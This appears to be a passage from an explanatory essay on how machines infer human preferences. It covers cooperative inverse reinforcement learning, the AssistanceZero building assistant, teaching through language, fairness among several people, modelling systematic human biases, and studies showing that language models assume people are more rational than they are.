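A robot also needs to compute its response in reasonable time. Malik and colleagues sped up the original CIRL solution by noticing that most of its search is unnecessary. The human knows her goal, and each plan the program evaluates for the robot specifies how the robot would respond to each of her actions. The program can use this to calculate the value of each action to her directly and keep only the actions she would take. The shortcut also works for a noisily rational human.

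The standard method took 395 seconds to solve a problem with two ingredients and three recipes, while the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, but the new one solved a problem with six in 0.31 seconds. Approximate versions of the new method handled a kitchen with about ten billion states.

The faster method let the researchers simulate what happens when the robot assumes the human is teaching but she isn't. With four recipes and a human who taught, the human and robot made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if her choices were noisy. When she acted as if she were alone, success fell to about 70% if she was perfectly rational and about 40% if she was not.

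Laidlaw and colleagues took a different approach to this dependence in their game, where players build with blocks in a version of Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant does not. The pair gains a point for each correct change to the blocks and loses one for each wrong change.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves by trial and error. An assistant that doesn't know the goal makes mostly wrong moves at first, so it learned to build almost nothing, and even the best variant completed only 7% of the house. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the house and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. With the same simulated builder, it completed 27% of the house and cut the builder's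 actions from 200 to 158.

An assistant that trains with a simulated builder can only be as good as the simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders. Those that maximised reward finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Those that imitated recordings of five people predicted people's individual actions well but worked too slowly. The researchers chose a builder that combined imitation with planning, which finished 44%. Half of the recordings were of people working with a human helper, so the simulation could learn any signals people give a helper without its designers having to decide in advance whether people teach.

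They then tested the assistant with real players. Each player built the same house five times, first for practice and then once each, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human, and with an assistant trained to imitate that expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the human scored 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitator 1.7. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others. The imitator was a weak comparison because it had only nine recorded games of the expert to copy. The study also did not test how much of the benefit came from interpreting actions pragmatically, but it does show that a robot can help real people without a perfect theory of how they teach.

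### Telling instead of showing

All these people had to teach without words, which is rarely necessary outside an experiment. Griffiths's group at Princeton extended the approach to language. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, with Griffiths among the senior authors, distinguish instructions, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", from descriptions, such as "blue mushrooms are worth −2". In their model, a speaker picks the words that will earn the listener the most over H choices, of which she can foresee only the first:

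value of the words = (1/H) × reward now + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward later

If H is 1, an instruction is best because it names the right mushroom. As H grows, descriptions become better, because the listener can apply them to mushrooms the speaker has never seen.

In the experiment, 99 people played mushroom guides and each advised 28 tourists, choosing their words from menus. Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see and zero, one or three that the guide could not. Guides mostly gave instructions when there was only one patch and descriptions when there were more, as the model predicts.

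The researchers then gave this advice to several simulated listeners and measured the average reward each would earn on later choices. A literal listener earned 0.79. A pragmatic listener that always assumed H was 1 earned 0.83, and one that always assumed H was 4 earned 0.91. A pragmatic listener that knew the true H earned 0.93, and one that inferred H from the kind of advice earned 0.94. Inferring H could earn more than knowing it because guides did not always follow the theory.

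This is the best evidence for the defender's reply to Milli and Dragan, because the listener that was unsure what kind of speaker it faced did best. Even the listeners with a fixed and often wrong assumption about the speaker beat the literal one, the opposite of what happened on the coloured tiles. But the literal listener had a handicap with instructions, which produced most of the gains from pragmatic interpretation. It learned nothing from "take the spotted red mushroom" about patches without that mushroom, so it picked at random there.

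Demonstration is sometimes a better way to teach than language. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teachers who demonstrated with teachers who used a chat window, and varied how much teacher and learner could both see. Demonstrators taught in much the same way regardless, but chat teachers had to change their language a great deal. Language was more precise when it worked, but many chat teachers named the most valuable objects at once and mentioned the worthless ones late or never. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), which used artificial agents instead of people, found that demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on harder ones. A robot that can learn from both would let people choose whichever suits what they want to teach.

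Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game for training chatbots. The actions would be messages, and the hidden goal would be a written task description. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task got done. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear, because training would reward it for completing the task rather than for a single pleasing answer. But the user would again be simulated, so the assistant could learn to rely on hints that real users don't give.

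### When two people want different things

A household robot may know exactly what each person wants and still not know what to cook for all of them. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people what a decision-maker should do in such cases. Participants played a hotel manager who had to serve one drink to two guests, and a table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one example, the guests' scores were 3 and 4 for the first drink, which is the most equal; 5 and 8 for the second, which is best for the worse-off guest; 4 and 11 for the third, which has the highest total; and 2 and 12 for the fourth, which makes one guest as happy as possible.

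Each participant made 20 such choices, and Gates and colleagues used a form of IRL to infer which of the four rules described them best. For 83% of participants, it was the second rule, making the worse-off guest as happy as possible, which economists call maximin. The share was 63% when a robot was the manager, 83% when the guests were friends and 71% when they were strangers, but the differences between conditions were not significant. Participants who imagined being one of the guests, without knowing which one, were more willing to gamble. Maximin still best described 48% of them, but 27% were best described by the rule that makes one guest as happy as possible.

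Another group served the same two guests twice. Maximin described 87% of these participants when the researchers added up both drinks, but only about half when they looked at each drink separately. Many people were apparently willing to let one guest do badly in the first round and make up for it in the second. A robot that tried to be fair at every meal would miss this.

The table of numbers let participants compare one guest's scores with another's, which a robot could not do from the guests' choices alone. As the tea example showed, choices reveal only β multiplied by value, so a robot that assumes the same β for everyone will mistake a guest who chooses consistently for one who cares more. Choices don't reveal a zero point either. Adding 5 to all of one guest's scores would not change his choices, but it could change which guest is worse off, and therefore which drink the robot should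 serve.

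## What can a machine learn from people who make systematic mistakes?

A robot that mistakes a walker for a teacher draws the wrong conclusion because its forward model doesn't fit the person. The same thing can happen when people fall short of their own goals in a systematic way. The noisily rational model of choice allows only random mistakes. For any β of zero or more, it gives the better of two options a probability of at least one half, so it can't fit someone who nearly always takes the worse option because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see the better one. A negative β would make her favour the worse option, but she would then favour it even when she could see both.

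### A near prize and a distant one

Suppose a person takes a near prize worth 1 to her and passes up a distant one. The machine starts with even odds that the distant prize is worth 2 or 0 to her, and β is 3. If she plans ahead and the distant prize is worth 2, she will take the near one with probability e³/(e³ + e⁶), about 0.05. If the distant prize is worth 0, she will take the near one with probability about 0.95. A machine that assumes she plans ahead therefore lowers its probability that she values the distant prize from 0.5 to about 0.05.

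Now suppose the machine allows an even chance that she looked only one step ahead, where the distant prize is out of sight. In that case she would take the near prize with probability 0.95 whatever she thought of the other. If she does value the distant prize, the overall probability of her choice is halfway between 0.05 and 0.95, or 0.50. The machine's belief that she values it becomes

0.5 × 0.50 / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.34

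If she takes the near prize three times, the gap between the two machines widens. The first machine now estimates the chance that she values the distant prize at about 1 in 8,000. The second machine's estimate settles at one third, because a short-sighted person would take the near prize every time. If she is short-sighted, more data of the same kind only make the first machine more confident in a mistake.

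Seeing her choose in a different situation would help more. Suppose that after her first choice someone puts the two prizes side by side, and she takes the one that used to be distant. The second machine's probability that she values that prize rises to 0.91, as does its probability that she is short-sighted. The first machine's probability that she values it only returns to 0.5, because the machine has to treat one of her two choices as a slip and cannot tell which.

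### Where the mistakes come from

The second machine succeeds because someone put short-sightedness on its list of hypotheses. Since the 1970s psychologists, led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have found many other systematic errors that could go on the list. Ho and Griffiths argue that engineers need a model that generalises to new situations and is accurate in them. The classical theory of rational choice generalises well, because anyone who knows a person's utilities can work out what she should do in any situation, but people often do something else. A list of biases is more accurate in the situations where psychologists found them, but it can't be used to predict which bias will dominate in a new situation.

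Resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use of limited time, attention and memory, aims at both. It treats each computation, such as recalling an outcome or comparing two options, as a mental action with a cost. The person chooses which computations to run and when to stop thinking and act. This choice is itself a Markov decision process, and the best way of deciding is the one that maximises

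expected value of the resulting action − cost of the computations

In the prize example, suppose she has to stop and think to find out whether the distant prize is worth 2 or 0 to her, and she considers the two equally likely. If she doesn't think, she can expect to get 1. If she does, she will get 2 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.5. Thinking is worthwhile only if the effort takes away less than 0.5 of that value. If every prize were ten times as valuable, thinking would be worthwhile as long as the effort took away less than 5. The theory therefore predicts that the same person will be short-sighted about snacks and careful about salaries, which a list of mistakes that merely included "short-sightedness" would not predict.

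Some familiar biases also make sense as ways to save mental effort. For example, people tend to give extreme outcomes too much weight when they judge a gamble. Ho and Griffiths explain that someone who can consider only a few possible outcomes gets a steadier, though biased, estimate of the gamble's worth by concentrating on the extremes.

Another approach is to learn people's errors from data. In a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, the entrants had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and psychological models generally beat standard machine learning. With 210 pairs in a later competition, fairly generic machine learning won. Peterson and colleagues, in their 2021 study of more than 10,000 pairs, also used neural networks to improve the theories themselves. In expected utility theory, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to

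exp(the sum of p × u(x) over its outcomes)

where p is the probability of outcome x and u(x) is its utility. The researchers kept this form and let a network find the shape of u that best fitted people's choices. For prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people depart from expected utility, a network also learned how people distort the probabilities.

Centaur, a 2025 language model, extends the data-driven approach beyond gambles. Its developers fine-tuned it on psychology experiments, and *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares it and other models with people. But a model trained only to predict behaviour can predict a mistake without identifying it as one. It might correctly predict that the person will take the near prize, but the prediction would be the same whether she disliked the distant prize or had overlooked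 it.

### Inferring preferences from where people look

Eye movements could help separate these cases, because they show part of the thinking that leads to a choice. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) modelled people choosing between a few snack foods shown on a screen. In the model, each moment spent looking at a snack gives the person a noisy sample of how much she would like it, but also carries a small penalty. She has to decide where to look next and when to stop. Many of the main patterns in people's eye movements matched the best solution to this problem. For instance, people look longer at snacks they value more, since they might choose those.

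*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* adds that gaze patterns are similar when people cannot see the snacks and have to remember where each one was. This suggests that gaze follows what people are thinking about, not only what they need to see. Researchers disagree about whether gaze also drives the decision, since people may look at a snack because they have already chosen it.

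Russek, Callaway and Griffiths, in *Inverting cognitive models with machine learning to infer preferences from fixations*, ran a model of this kind backwards to infer preferences from fixations, the points where the eyes rest. A neural network could learn to do this, but it would need more eye-tracking data than researchers usually have. The cognitive model can generate the missing data. The researchers give it values for the snacks and it simulates the fixations, so they know the correct values for every simulated example.

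They first showed that a network could recover the values behind simulated fixations. They then trained a network to predict, from real people's fixations, how much those people said they liked each food. Pretraining the network on simulated data helped. The full method predicted preferences only slightly better than inferring them from choices alone, but it can also make a prediction before the person has chosen anything.

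The gain may be small partly because the task put a few snacks in plain view and the choice itself was already informative. Gaze could be more useful in a supermarket, where a shopper who never looked at the top shelf hasn't shown whether she likes what is on it.

### Four explanations of the same behaviour

Even a machine that could predict everything a person would ever do might not know what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. The machine observes only the behaviour that the two produce together, and for any behaviour and any reward function there is some planner that connects them. The person who took the near prize could be any of these:

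| What she wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| The distant prize | She looks only one step ahead |
| Exactly what she does | She always takes the best action |
| The opposite of what she does | She always takes the worst action |
| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |

Putting the prizes side by side helped when the machine was considering only short-sightedness and planning ahead. But that arrangement cannot rule out the last three explanations, because each of them can fit whatever she does next.

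When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The last three explanations need little more than that program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The first must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

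Armstrong and Mindermann prove only part of this argument, that the strange explanations are nearly as simple as possible in any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and support this by pointing out how much people disagree about what counts as rational. But they also prove that any sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the person has the opposite goals and acts against them, so a machine can't use simplicity to choose between the two.

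People nevertheless often agree in their interpretations of one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and argue that a machine cannot learn these assumptions from observation alone. The machine still needs them if it asks the person what she wants. Her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and the machine has to assume that she knows what she wants and reports it honestly. Even her judgement of her own values can change with the order of the questions.

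Resource rationality could supply some of the missing assumptions. It rules out the person who always takes the worst action, since no sensible use of a mind would lead her to do that. It also counts against the person who wants nothing, who would have no reason to put effort into thinking. It doesn't rule out someone whose actions match her desires exactly and who finds thinking effortless, or settle whether the person in the example thought the distant prize worthless or found that thinking about it took too much effort. A machine could estimate how much effort thinking takes her from her gaze, from how long she takes, or from whether she chooses differently when the stakes rise, but only by assuming that this effort stays much the same across situations.

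Armstrong and Mindermann raised two objections to this approach. Working out which biases are efficient seems extremely difficult in practice, and the approach assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection is weaker if people learn how to think during their own lives. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, an artificial agent learned from reward which computations to run in the snack task. But what shapes a habit may not be what a person values on reflection, as with a smoker whose habits may be very efficient at obtaining the next cigarette.

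Resource rationality adds a normative assumption of its own, that people's ways of thinking serve what they value. This is more plausible than assuming that people choose flawlessly, and researchers can test the behaviour it predicts. But they cannot confirm from behaviour alone that the person would endorse the goal being served.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

If the machine has the right model of someone's errors, the errors can help it infer what that person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random noise. They produced each kind by changing part of the Bellman equation, and measured how well an observer could infer the true reward function. They used simulations because a real person's reward function is unknown, so they couldn't have checked the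 observer's inferences against it.

In one grid, a person can walk around a hole to a reward worth 4 or go to a nearby one that is worth either 1 or 0 to her. A rational person heads for the larger reward in both cases, so a machine can't infer the smaller reward's value from her route. A short-sighted person goes to the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so the machine can infer its value from where she goes.

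The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the observer did no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead drove worse, which made their goals easier to infer. Those who cared most about speed, for instance, left the road to overtake. From the three-step drivers, the observer learned about as much, on average, as if it had narrowed the four possibilities to two.

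In 20 randomly generated environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, given the right degree of irrationality and enough data. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Even random noise can help, because a person who chooses somewhat randomly takes tea more often the more she prefers it, while a perfectly rational person who prefers tea takes it every time, however slight her preference.

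These gains depend on the observer's model of the person. When the observer assumed noisy rationality but the simulated person had a systematic bias, the observer's conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. In the prize example, if she is short-sighted and does want the distant prize, a 0.05 probability that she wants it is further from the truth than the 0.5 the machine started with.

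An approximate model of a person's bias was often good enough. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its degree usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, and so did one that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. This makes the need for normative assumptions easier to meet, since they don't have to be exact. But each simulated person had a single bias from a known list, whereas real people have several at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, as a way of teaching it.

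### What language models assume about people

Many people now get help from language models, which learn their assumptions about human behaviour in training. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues, including Griffiths, tested five models on two tasks. In the first, the models predicted which of two gambles a person would choose in 9,831 problems from the collection Peterson's group had studied. In the second, the models compared choices two at a time by how strongly each suggested what the chooser wanted, using the 47 choices that Jern, Lucas and Kemp had asked adults to rank.

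These are the correlations when the researchers told the models to reason step by step, with candies as the items in the second task:

| Model | Predictions and people's actual choices | Predictions and the highest expected value | Inferences and people's inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
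| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would follow the rule of taking the gamble with the highest expected value far more closely than they do. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with this rule. The models gave similar results when asked to predict what share of people would choose each gamble, or to choose as if they were participants. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's predictions followed the rule much less closely, with a correlation of 0.41, but matched people's choices no better, with a correlation of 0.60. It seems to have ignored the probabilities in some problems. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to human choices than its predictions for humans were.

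In the second task, the stronger models' inferences agreed closely with people's. The agreement was weaker when the items were electric shocks, with a correlation of 0.87 for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match people's expectations of others' behavior more closely than people's actual behavior. This would explain why a model can seem human to its users while predicting their behavior badly. It also means a human judge may not notice when a model infers the wrong preference, because the judge may make the same mistake.

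The candy task, however, is weak evidence about that danger. Its choices involve nothing distant or hard to work out, so it doesn't show how a model would interpret someone who had overlooked a better option. Earlier research found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices between gambles, so they couldn't measure whether the models make this error more than people do.

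The inference experiments ran in April and May 2024, and all five models are now old. Several studies from 2026 cover newer models, but they test what the models choose for themselves, not what the models predict people will choose. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave variations on three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of an ideal maximiser of expected payoff, but at 0.42 or lower with people's choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models choose more rationally when they reason before answering.

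Newer models are still open to influences that affect people. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure, such as buying a treat, as when it suggested a practical purchase. People shift in the same direction because, according to the theory of human choice that the study tested, they care less about price and more about quality when they want a treat. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both of these changes. A model that used its own choices to predict its user's might correctly expect her to buy the better jam as a treat but misjudge how high a price would put her off.
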